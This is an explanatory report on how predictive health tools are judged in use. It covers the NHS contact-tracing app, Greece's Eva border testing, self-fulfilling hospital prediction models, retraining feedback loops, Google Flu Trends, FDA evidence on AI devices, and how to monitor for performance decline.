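The strongest evidence for tracing apps comes from England and Wales, where the NHS app launched on 24 September 2020 and sent about 1.7 million notifications by the end of the year. Wymant and colleagues estimated that 6% of the people notified later reported a positive test, similar to the 6.9% among close contacts found by manual tracers. The app also notified more than four people for each infected user who agreed to have contacts notified, while manual tracers reached 1.8 contacts per case. English tracers therefore left far more contacts for an app to find than tracers in New South Wales did.

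To estimate how many cases the app had prevented, the team used two methods. The first was a model that multiplies five quantities:

- the number of notifications
- the share of notified people who are infected
- the share of their infectious period that remains before they find out some other way
- how far they reduce contact with others
- the number of later infections each of them would otherwise have started

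The app averted an estimated 284,000 cases by the end of 2020 (range 108,000 to 450,000). About 1.9 million cases occurred in that time, so the app would have prevented about 13% of the cases expected without it.

The least certain input was how people behaved after a notification. In one set of surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said they followed the rules properly, while other surveys found adherence above 80%. Wymant and colleagues assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of onward infections. The result also depends heavily on including the infections that infected people's contacts, and their contacts' contacts, would have gone on to cause. About 100,000 of the people notified tested positive, and the model's total of nearly three averted cases for each of them is possible only if these later infections are counted.

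Counting whole chains of transmission is reasonable, and it helps explain how an app with such low coverage could have a noticeable effect. If an app prevents 2% of infections in each round of transmission, and rounds are about six days apart, the fifteenth round is 26% smaller after three months than it would have been. This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, but without the app, a government might have responded to the extra cases with an earlier lockdown.

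The second method compared neighbouring areas where different shares of people used the app, and gave a much higher estimate of 594,000 cases averted (confidence interval 317,000 to 914,000). But app use was higher in rural and richer areas, and it was associated with case numbers from before the app existed, so something else about these areas was affecting infections. The team allowed for this by comparing only neighbouring areas with similar early case numbers. They acknowledge that some bias may remain and consider a figure between the two estimates most likely.

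An accidental experiment supports the idea that the app had a real effect. An update in late October 2020 nearly tripled the number of notifications per case, and the estimated effect then rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. In the model, this rise largely follows from the extra notifications, which are one of its inputs, but the comparison of areas didn't use notification data.

Kendall and colleagues estimated that the app averted 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. They could use only the first method for the full year, because by 2021 people were travelling more between areas and immunity varied. Some of the team worked at the agency that ran the app. The estimates are better evidence than the projections made before launch because they use real notifications and test results, but they don't come from a randomised trial.

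Reviews that combine many studies call for the same caution. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* reports that digital tracing reduced the spread of infection and deaths by over 60%, but 24 of its 37 studies were modelling exercises.

### Did the risk score predict infection?

Ferretti and colleagues compared the NHS app's risk scores with reported infections, using 7 million notifications from April 2021 to February 2022. Higher scores were associated with more positive tests. Within a single 30-minute window, the chance of a reported infection rose almost exactly in proportion to the score.

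This is compatible with the results from the tram because most infections came from much longer encounters. The median exposure was 40 minutes for all notified contacts and 6 hours for those who caught the virus. A phone takes only about three readings in 15 minutes, so one misleading reflection has a large effect. Over several hours the errors have more chance to even out, and duration alone is a good predictor of infection. For short encounters, the chance of a reported infection rose by 1.1 percentage points per hour. Household members made up 6% of contacts and 41% of transmissions.

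The score was still far from precise for individuals. The best simple predictor, which combined exposure length with the local infection rate, had an AUROC of 0.73. The data covered only people the app had notified, so they can't show how many infected contacts it missed. Some of the pattern could also reflect testing habits, because people who know they have been close to a case may be more likely to take a test.

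### The mass notifications of July 2021

As England lifted its restrictions in the summer of 2021, infections rose and so did notifications, a surge that newspapers called the "pingdemic". At the peak in July, the app and the manual tracers together sent more than 1.5 million notifications a week. The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September, possibly because of bad publicity.

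Most of the people who had to stay at home were not infected. In Ferretti's data, about 3.4% of those notified later reported a positive test. Many infections went unreported, but even if the true figure was three times as high, about nine in ten of those notified were not infected. A positive predictive value of 10% may be acceptable when the response is a free test, but it is harder to justify when people must stay at home for up to ten days, especially if they lose wages. From mid-August, the government advised fully vaccinated contacts to take a test instead of isolating.

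In the same data, notifying only people exposed for more than an hour would have more than halved the number of notifications and kept more than 80% of the benefit, because these longer exposures accounted for 82% of the detected transmissions. Ferretti and colleagues also modelled a milder "amber" warning, which asked people at medium risk to take a test, and estimated that it could cut the social and economic costs by 30% to 50% with a similar effect on infections.

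These findings appeared in December 2023, too late to help. The threshold had stayed at 1.11 throughout the eleven months of data. The researchers believe that, with preparation, such an analysis could be done within weeks of a new disease emerging.

### Eva at the Greek border

Greece used a system that learned from its results every day. When the country reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020, it had too few tests for everyone arriving. *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic* describes how travellers filled in a form at least 48 hours ahead, giving their point of departure and other countries they had recently stayed in. Each received a QR code, which staff scanned at the border before either sending the traveller for a PCR test or letting them through.

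That summer, a machine-learning system called Eva began selecting which travellers to test. It grouped them by where they came from and characteristics such as age and sex, and used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each group. It then divided the next day's tests among the groups and used the results to update its estimates.

If Eva had tested only the groups with the highest known rates, it would have learned nothing about the others. Suppose its records show the following:

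| Group | Recent tests | Positive | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Group A is the best place to look for infections today. Group C seems the safest, but with only ten tests, its true rate could be as high as 26%. It therefore makes sense to use most of the tests on A, some on C, and fewer on B, whose rate is low and well known. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who has to work out which slot machine ("one-armed bandit") pays best while playing them.

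Random testing finds infections only at the average rate. If a fifth of arrivals have a 3% infection rate and the rest have 1%, 1,000 random tests will find about 14 infected people, while 1,000 tests in the higher-risk group will find about 30. Eva's developers reported in 2021 that it had found considerably more infected travellers without symptoms than random testing would have. Greece didn't run the two policies side by side, so the developers had to estimate what random testing would have found from Eva's results.

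Eva's task was also easier to learn than a tracing app's. A PCR test soon showed whether each selected traveller was infected, whereas an app received no result for the contacts it failed to notify. But Eva had results only for the people it tested, and its groups depended on travellers filling in the form truthfully. The comparison with random testing counts infections found at the border, not infections prevented in Greece, which also depended on whether travellers isolated while waiting for their results.

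## When predictions change the outcomes and data they are judged by

Greece's Eva could learn safely from its own results, because testing a traveller doesn't change whether that traveller is infected. Models that predict death or illness are harder to check, because doctors who act on a prediction can change the outcome. This can make a harmful model look accurate or a helpful one look wrong.

### The asthma rule

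Ordinary care can distort the data used to train a model before anyone has used the model. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models on pneumonia records in which patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because they had received intensive care.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project caught the mistake. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, but they couldn't read it in the network. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried more about patterns they didn't know of. For example, the network might also have rated pregnant women as low risk because they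 receive more aggressive care. The team decided to use logistic regression on patients instead, so the network never influenced anyone's treatment.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of model on records from 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up a separate, visible contribution from each factor. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It learned the asthma rule again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, possibly for the same reason. An expert can delete or redraw such a contribution, but can't get the correct value from the records, because they don't show how patients with asthma would have done at home.

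In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said the uncorrected model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients will do with their usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to send someone home is about to change that care.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

If doctors had sent patients with asthma home, the resulting deaths would have shown that the rule was wrong. In other situations, the deaths make the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest.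 It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy extends life only for those with fast-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model in use |
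|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Twenty more people die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the launch had gone well.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after launch. They prove that such a model can harm patients in a simplified setting. The proof assumes that patients fall into two groups, that doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, that the model leads them to treat only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The result holds however accurate the model was on the old data, so good external validation doesn't rule out harm. In this setting, the meaning of a change in AUROC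 depends on the outcome and on whether doctors previously treated everyone or nobody.

| Who gets treatment after launch | Before launch | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good predicted survival | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good predicted survival | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
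| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |

The team used no patient data, so the paper can't show how often this happens. In their numerical experiments, treatment effects of ordinary size produced harmful, self-fulfilling models, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do use predictions this way in small-cell lung cancer, where they use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly.

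*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another hypothetical example, involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. A hospital might reasonably refuse ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which might exclude patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients would then die. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's records wouldn't show the improvement, because none of them would be receiving ECMO. Child-protection records have a similar gap for families whom officials never investigate.

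When a patient dies after doctors withhold treatment, the death looks the same in the records whether or not treatment would have worked. So even if the patient would have died anyway, no one can confirm from the records that the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these cases as self-fulfilling because the prediction still affects how the outcome comes about, which makes the outcome harder to learn from.

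### What steady calibration means

Checking calibration would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive but only 30% did. However, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model whose calibration stays good after launch has not improved treatment.

Let π₀(*x*) be 1 if doctors treated patients in group *x* before the launch and 0 if they didn't, and let π₁(*x*) be the same for the period after the launch. Let *Y*₁ be a patient's outcome with treatment and *Y*₀ the outcome without it. A model that was calibrated before the launch will also be calibrated afterwards if and only if, for every group *x*,

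π₀(*x*) = π₁(*x*)  or  P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *x*) = P(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*)

Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to it. In both cases, the model has not affected the patients' outcomes.

The proof concerns perfect calibration in the two-group setting. In a real hospital, a benefit might be too small to show up in the calibration figures. When many kinds of patients share the same score, gains for some could cancel losses for others. A model that changes no treatment may still help a hospital plan its beds.

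Poor calibration after launch could mean either harm or benefit. If nothing else has changed, survival below the prediction suggests harm, and survival above it suggests benefit. Retraining removes this clue. In the radiotherapy example, a model retrained on the new records would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and be perfectly calibrated, while the hospital went on withholding the treatment that helped them.

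### Successful predictions that look wrong

A model can also appear less accurate because staff act on its predictions and prevent deaths. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 40% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and 40 of them would die with ordinary care. The hospital has set its alert threshold at 30%, so staff receive alerts about all 100 and give a treatment that halves the deaths to 20. In the hospital's records, the model now appears to overpredict risk by a factor of two.

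If the hospital also has 900 lower-risk patients, 45 of whom die, the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.61. The share of alerts followed by a death falls from 40% to 20%. A manager who looked only at these figures might switch off a tool that had prevented 20 deaths.

Retraining on the new records would also undo the benefit, because the new model would give the same kind of patient a 20% risk, which is below the threshold.

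| Model | Predicted risk | Alert? | Deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 40 |
| Retrained again | 40% | Yes | 20 |

Each update fits the latest records perfectly, but under every second version, 20 people die whom the hospital could have saved. Retraining on old and new records together would reduce the swings, but the model would still underestimate the risk for untreated patients.

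*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same effect in models that predict hospital readmission, when extra follow-up keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital.

### The Mount Sinai simulation

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this process with the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The final version appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023.

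The team assumed that staff would act on some of the model's correct warnings and prevent the predicted outcome, so they changed those patients' records, for example from "died" to "survived". They varied the share of correct warnings that succeeded from 5% to 75%, and always set the alert threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%.

In the first scenario, a hospital regularly retrains a model that predicts death. The team divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained the model on one, simulated its use in the next, and then retrained it. Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. With that drop in specificity, the model would wrongly flag 730 of every 1,000 patients who would survive, up from 560. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the example of the 100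 patients.

In the second scenario, a hospital first uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later builds one that predicts death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. If half of the correct kidney warnings prevented a death, the data instead recorded 185 of these patients as survivors, although they had arrived just as ill. The death model's specificity was then 0.54, compared with 0.63 if the hospital had never used the kidney model.

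In the third scenario, both models run at once. If a doctor acts on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction is then out of date.

I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the ranges from the final version.

| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retraining a death model once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
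| Building a death model after a kidney model has been in use | 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Using both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

These are relative losses. A fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 is 17 percentage points, or 39% of the original figure.

The 2022 version also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model had cleared and that 1% of those it had correctly cleared would die as a result. This probably helps explain how so few successful warnings could do so much damage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would have died without the model. At the settings above, the warnings would save four or five of them, but neglect would kill about four others. Those four look healthy in the records, so to keep sensitivity at 90%, the retrained model has to flag more patients who look healthy, most of whom really are healthy. The size of the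 loss therefore depends partly on a rate of neglect that the team assumed rather than measured.

Retraining can work well when predictions have not affected the records. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on emergency department records from 2018 to 2023. The model's average AUROC was 0.875 without updates and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Nobody had acted on the predictions, so the new records showed real changes in patients and practice. A hospital can't assume the same of records from wards where a model has been sending alerts.

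Vaid's results come entirely from simulations, and direct evidence from working hospitals is scarce. Recent papers on these feedback loops mostly offer theory, methods and invented examples. Sepsis rates did not change after Epic's second model launched, which suggests that any loop there was small. Loops could still be important elsewhere, particularly where an alert leads clinicians to give or withhold a very effective treatment.

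### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known public-health case of a tool that lost accuracy as its data changed, but most of what went wrong was not a feedback loop. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu-like illness in the United States about two weeks before official figures came out. From some 50 million search terms, its developers picked a small set whose use had most closely followed the CDC's data on doctor visits. They then fitted a straight line:

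share of doctor visits = α + β × share of searches

With so many terms to choose from, some were bound to match by chance or because they followed the seasons. The developers removed terms about high school basketball, which is popular in winter but has nothing to do with flu.

Google Flu Trends looked accurate at first. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), Google's own account, reports an average error of 0.30 percentage points from the launch until the 2012–13 season. It says the tool slightly underestimated the 2009 swine flu pandemic, after which Google revised it. But *Reassessing Google Flu Trends data* found that the tool had completely missed the pandemic's first wave.

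In January 2013, Google Flu Trends estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, when the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage, which they thought had led worried people to search for flu without having it. The tool could filter out surges in searches that lasted a few days, but this one lasted all season.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt that news coverage was the main cause of the tool's overestimates. Coverage was probably at least as heavy during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, but Google's chart of news volume seems to start only in 2010. The tool had also been wrong for longer than Google's explanation suggests. In the first week of 2012, its estimate was 65% above the CDC's, but few people noticed because flu was less common then. Its estimates were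 too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine were at least partly responsible. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. The timing fits, but outsiders couldn't test the explanation properly because Google kept the list of search terms secret.

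Both explanations describe concept shift, in which the same number of searches comes to correspond to a different amount of illness. Neither describes a feedback loop unless the tool's own estimates caused the news coverage or the changes to the search engine, and there is no evidence that they did. Something closer to a loop happened at the launch, when the *New York Times* printed one of the tool's search terms and searches for it immediately rose. But publicity about the tool distorted the data, rather than the tool's estimates. Google kept the other terms secret to prevent a repeat.

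Errors in Google Flu Trends were also easier to see than those in a hospital model, because the CDC got its figures from doctors' surgeries regardless of what Google predicted. Google revised the model again in 2013, but its estimate for the next season's peak was still about 30% too high. Over 30 weeks, its average error was 0.21 points, not significantly better than the 0.23 from a simple forecast based on the CDC's earlier reports and the time of year. Combining Google's estimates with the CDC data cut the error to 0.09, so the searches contained useful information.

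### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to record which predictions staff acted on and what they did. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* calls for hospitals to start tracking affected patients promptly. This adds to staff paperwork and only partly solves the problem. Vaid and colleagues tried retraining the model with a marker for patients whose treatment had changed, and also without those patients. Neither method restored the lost specificity in the first scenario, or helped noticeably in the second when many warnings had been effective.

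Leaving out treated patients creates its own bias, because they were at highest risk. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving affected outcomes less weight instead of dropping them, though this also leaves the model with less information to learn from. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain why statistical adjustment often can't correct this bias. If a hospital treats everyone above a risk threshold, it has no untreated high-risk patients whose outcomes could stand in for the missing ones.

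A hospital can create a comparison group by withholding some alerts at random. Suppose it does this for half of 100 patients with a predicted 40% risk of death. About 20 of the 50 patients without an alert die, compared with 10 of the 50 with one. The hospital learns that the model's predictions are still right for patients without the treatment and that the alerts halve the death rate. However, alerts would have prevented about ten of the deaths in the group without them. If the hospital withheld only a tenth of the alerts, about four of the ten patients without one would die, including about two whom an alert would have saved. Four deaths among ten patients are compatible with a true risk from 12% to 74%, so the hospital would have to continue for a long time to learn much.

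Withholding alerts from some patients is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help, as in MetroHealth's sepsis trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers instead of patients, so that only some caregivers can use the model. Pausing the whole programme would also provide untreated patients, but Chen and colleagues point out that the hospital would have to find other work for its staff or send them home.

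Chen and colleagues developed a way to calculate the AUROC from a trial's treated patients as well as its untreated ones. Their method gives more weight to treated patients who would probably have had the outcome without treatment. Averaging the AUROCs from the two groups instead can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model, because a model that gives its highest scores to the people whom treatment helps most will look poor among treated patients. Few of those high-scoring patients go on to have the predicted outcome once they are treated.

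Hospitals that can't withhold alerts can estimate their effect by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, since the two groups are usually very similar. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change over time. The method provides little information about patients far above the threshold, who may benefit most.

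Developers can also build models that predict a patient's risk without treatment, or under each available treatment. In the example with 100 patients, such a model would still estimate the untreated risk at 40% after the alerts had started to work, so retraining would not switch them off. The effect of treatment is hard to learn. An ordinary model often associates blood-pressure drugs with higher risk, because doctors prescribe them to people already at high risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) explains that developers can replace this association with the drug's true effect, but the model then predicts less accurately. The paper proposes using an ordinary model for a patient's first prediction and a second component for later changes in treatment.

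Estimating the true effects of doctors' choices requires large randomised trials, or records of everything that influenced both those choices and the outcome. The pneumonia project had neither for patients with asthma. A trial that sent some of them home at random would have been unethical because it could have led to deaths.

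## How often tools fail in use, and which checks find it

Epic's first sepsis model and Google Flu Trends are famous because they failed. Tools that work attract less attention, and so do tools that fail in hospitals where nobody measures the results. A list of well-known cases therefore can't show how often tools fail. Researchers would need a sample of tools chosen without regard to whether they worked, and nobody has a good one.

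### Accuracy at home and elsewhere

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far. The researchers began with 296,499 articles on AI published between 1998 and January 2024 in MEDLINE, a database of medical research. Text-sorting software narrowed these to 6,188 about models that inform decisions on patients, and then to 510 about models that regulators had approved or hospitals were using. The researchers checked these 510 by hand and dropped 339, about two-thirds, because they lacked figures on accuracy or on the patients. The remaining 171 studies covered 209,772 patients.

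Where a study compared AI with clinicians, both had assessed the same cases.

| Where the tool was tested | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All settings | 81.7% | 77.8% |
| The country or city where it was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |

Clinicians did about equally well on internal and external cases, which suggests that the external cases were not much harder. The AI's average was almost nine points lower on external cases. But the two rows cover different studies, so this gap does not show how much any one tool's performance fell.

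The last row doesn't establish that the AI matches clinicians. The two-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.45), but the data are also compatible with the AI being several points worse. Chen and colleagues see some good news in the row, because a tool that merely matches a competent doctor could help where doctors are scarce. In lower-middle-income countries, however, the AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. That difference was not significant either, but fewer than one in twenty of the patient groups came from those countries, and none from low-income ones.

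Accuracy here means the share of all predictions that are correct, and this measure can mislead. If 5% of patients have a disease, software that never flags anyone is 95% accurate. The review also compares AI alone with clinicians alone, whereas most hospitals want to know how well clinicians perform with the tool. It supports the view that tools tend to lose accuracy outside the sites where they were developed, but it doesn't give the share that fail.

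The outside tests of Epic's prediction tools are a much smaller sample, but they have the advantage that one company made all the tools. Two of the five tools that Patel and colleagues pooled had AUROCs within 0.03 of Epic's own figures, and the other three fell more than 0.10 below them.

*The State of Clinical AI*, a January 2026 report from a Stanford-Harvard research network called ARISE, gives no failure rate either. It covers the most influential studies of 2025, which are also a selected group. According to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), the report found the most consistent benefits where AI supported clinicians instead of replacing them. The report's figure that only 5% of more than 500 studies used real patient data comes from a review by Bedi and colleagues in *JAMA*. Nearly half of the reviewed studies used exam-style questions, a common way to test chatbots, so the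 figure is weak evidence about sepsis alerts or imaging software.

### What the FDA's records show

Two teams have counted how many AI devices are backed by evidence about patients' health. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Six summaries reported a randomised trial and three reported patient outcomes. Almost half didn't report the study design.

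Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every device authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of the trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

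The second study's title claims more than its method can support. The team found trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's pages, and a trial that a hospital began after clearance may not appear there. The true number is probably higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Neither count covers software outside the FDA's device list, such as Optum's cost score.

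A lack of trials doesn't mean that a device fails. Recalls and injury reports mostly record problems other than poor AI performance. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include a weak battery, a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, and grease that left marks on head scans. Only one of their examples is a software recall for low sensitivity.

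Ren and colleagues also report that companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the link between studies and recalls is uncertain. After adjustment for other features, devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with one, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52. They counted this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability, a lower threshold than usual.

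Reports of malfunctions and injuries are even less informative. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports on 36 devices in the FDA's public database, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, much of the database is blank, vague or misleading, and it doesn't record whether a model's training data resembled the patients it was used on. Someone also has to notice a fault to report it, and staff treating a patient with sepsis don't see that a model missed the case.

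### Five checks

A hospital that wants to know whether its own tool works can use five checks, normally in this order.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation on stored records | Poor ranking or calibration on the site's patients, or an unsuitable threshold | Faults in live data, staff reactions |
| Silent mode | Missing or altered inputs, late results, too many alerts | Staff reactions, effects on patients |
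| Staged rollout | Ignored alerts, extra work, faults that appear only in daily use | Rare harms, and any benefit if there is no comparison group |
| Monitoring after launch | A later loss of accuracy, a change in patients or data | Small declines where cases are few, effects on patients |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better or worse | Whether the result holds at another site or years later |

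In a staged rollout, the hospital introduces the tool in one ward or to a few clinicians and then extends it. The first users are often volunteers who like the tool, so their experience may be better than average. If the hospital randomly chooses which wards go first, the waiting wards provide a fair comparison. Small pilots can also miss rare harms. If 100 patients pass through without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

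Randomised trials come last partly because they need so many patients. If a tool cuts deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Companies also have little reason to pay for such trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward start-ups for clearance, and that insurers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit.

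Not every tool needs a trial that large. *Adaptive validation strategies for real-world clinical artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes matching the study design to the kind of tool, because technical measures often don't predict clinical impact. Software that moves urgent X-rays up a radiologist's list can do less damage than software that helps decide who gets chemotherapy.

### One deployment in Montreal

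Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe most of these steps at the Montreal Heart Institute. PACS-AI is free software for running imaging models on a hospital's own computers. One of the models, CathEF, uses video from a coronary angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, to estimate how strongly the heart is pumping. Doctors usually measure this with an ultrasound scan, which is often unavailable during the procedure.

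CathEF first ran in silent mode. The hospital then showed doctors its results and kept monitoring them. In a test on 207 patients at two hospitals, its AUROC was 0.90 for clearly weakened hearts and 0.84 for a wider group that included milder cases. It performed worse when the blockage was in the right coronary artery.

In live use between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the system sent 607 jobs to CathEF and two other angiogram models, and 92 (15%) failed because the files contained no diagnostic angiogram to analyse. Testing on stored data would probably have missed this problem, because a researcher preparing the test set would have left those files out. Doctors see a reason for each failure on their screen, so that they don't mistake a missing result for a normal one.

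An audit of the other models waiting to be added to the system found missing files and one label with the wrong scan type. The hospital has not shown doctors the results from any of those models.

Doctors can also rate each result. Over 13 weeks, 78% of 638 ratings were positive, and the most common complaint was that the model had missed something important. The ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports, so 78% can't be taken as the system's accuracy. The share of all reports that were acceptable could be anywhere from 12%, if every unrated report were wrong, to 97%, if every one were right. Kadoury and colleagues, who built the system, warn that doctors look more often at flagged or surprising cases, so the ratings aren't a fair sample. They make no claim about patients' health.

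### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Monitoring is the least developed of the five checks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as manual and sporadic. It cites a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

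Even a hospital that monitors carefully may have too few cases to learn much. If a tool's measured sensitivity is *s* and the hospital had *n* true cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

If a hospital measures a sensitivity of 60% from 30 true cases in a month, the margin of error is 17.5 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could be from about 42% to 78%. The hospital would need about 190 true cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%. The table also shows how long it would take to collect that many.

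| True cases a month | Margin after one month | Time to detect a fall from 60% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.5 points | More than 6 months |
| 100 | 9.6 points | About 2 months |
| 300 | 5.5 points | Less than 3 weeks |

These times apply only if the hospital knows the original 60% exactly. If the hospital estimated that figure from local records, it needs about 390 cases from before the decline and 390 from after. At 30 cases a month, collecting the second group alone takes 13 months.

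Failures in smaller groups of patients are even harder to detect. Average accuracy can stay at 80% while accuracy for a tenth of the patients falls from 80% to 50%, if it rises to about 83% for everyone else. If that tenth accounts for three of the 30 monthly cases, detecting a ten-point fall in sensitivity within the group would take more than five years.

Measuring positive predictive value takes fairly little extra work, because staff already examine the patients with alerts. To measure sensitivity, they must also find the cases that the tool missed by checking patients without alerts, or at least a random sample of them, as in the Indian audit of Google's eye software. Treatment complicates both figures, because if treatment after an alert prevents the predicted illness, the alert looks like a false alarm.

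Some outcomes take a long time to observe. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a court will remove a child within two years, so the county can't fully judge this month's scores until two years have passed. A hospital can substitute an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues caution that such substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time.

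### Statistical tests and simpler warnings

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional looks at the averages with formal tests. The hospital first decides how large a decline it will tolerate, called τ. If *M*₀ is the tool's performance before launch and *M*₁ its performance now, the test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ  and  H₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

The hospital acts only if the data would be unlikely had the tool's performance not declined, so it knows in advance how often each test will raise a false alarm. Each additional test adds another chance of one. With 20 independent measures tested monthly, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% every month. Statistical corrections can reduce that chance, but stricter tests take longer to detect a real decline.

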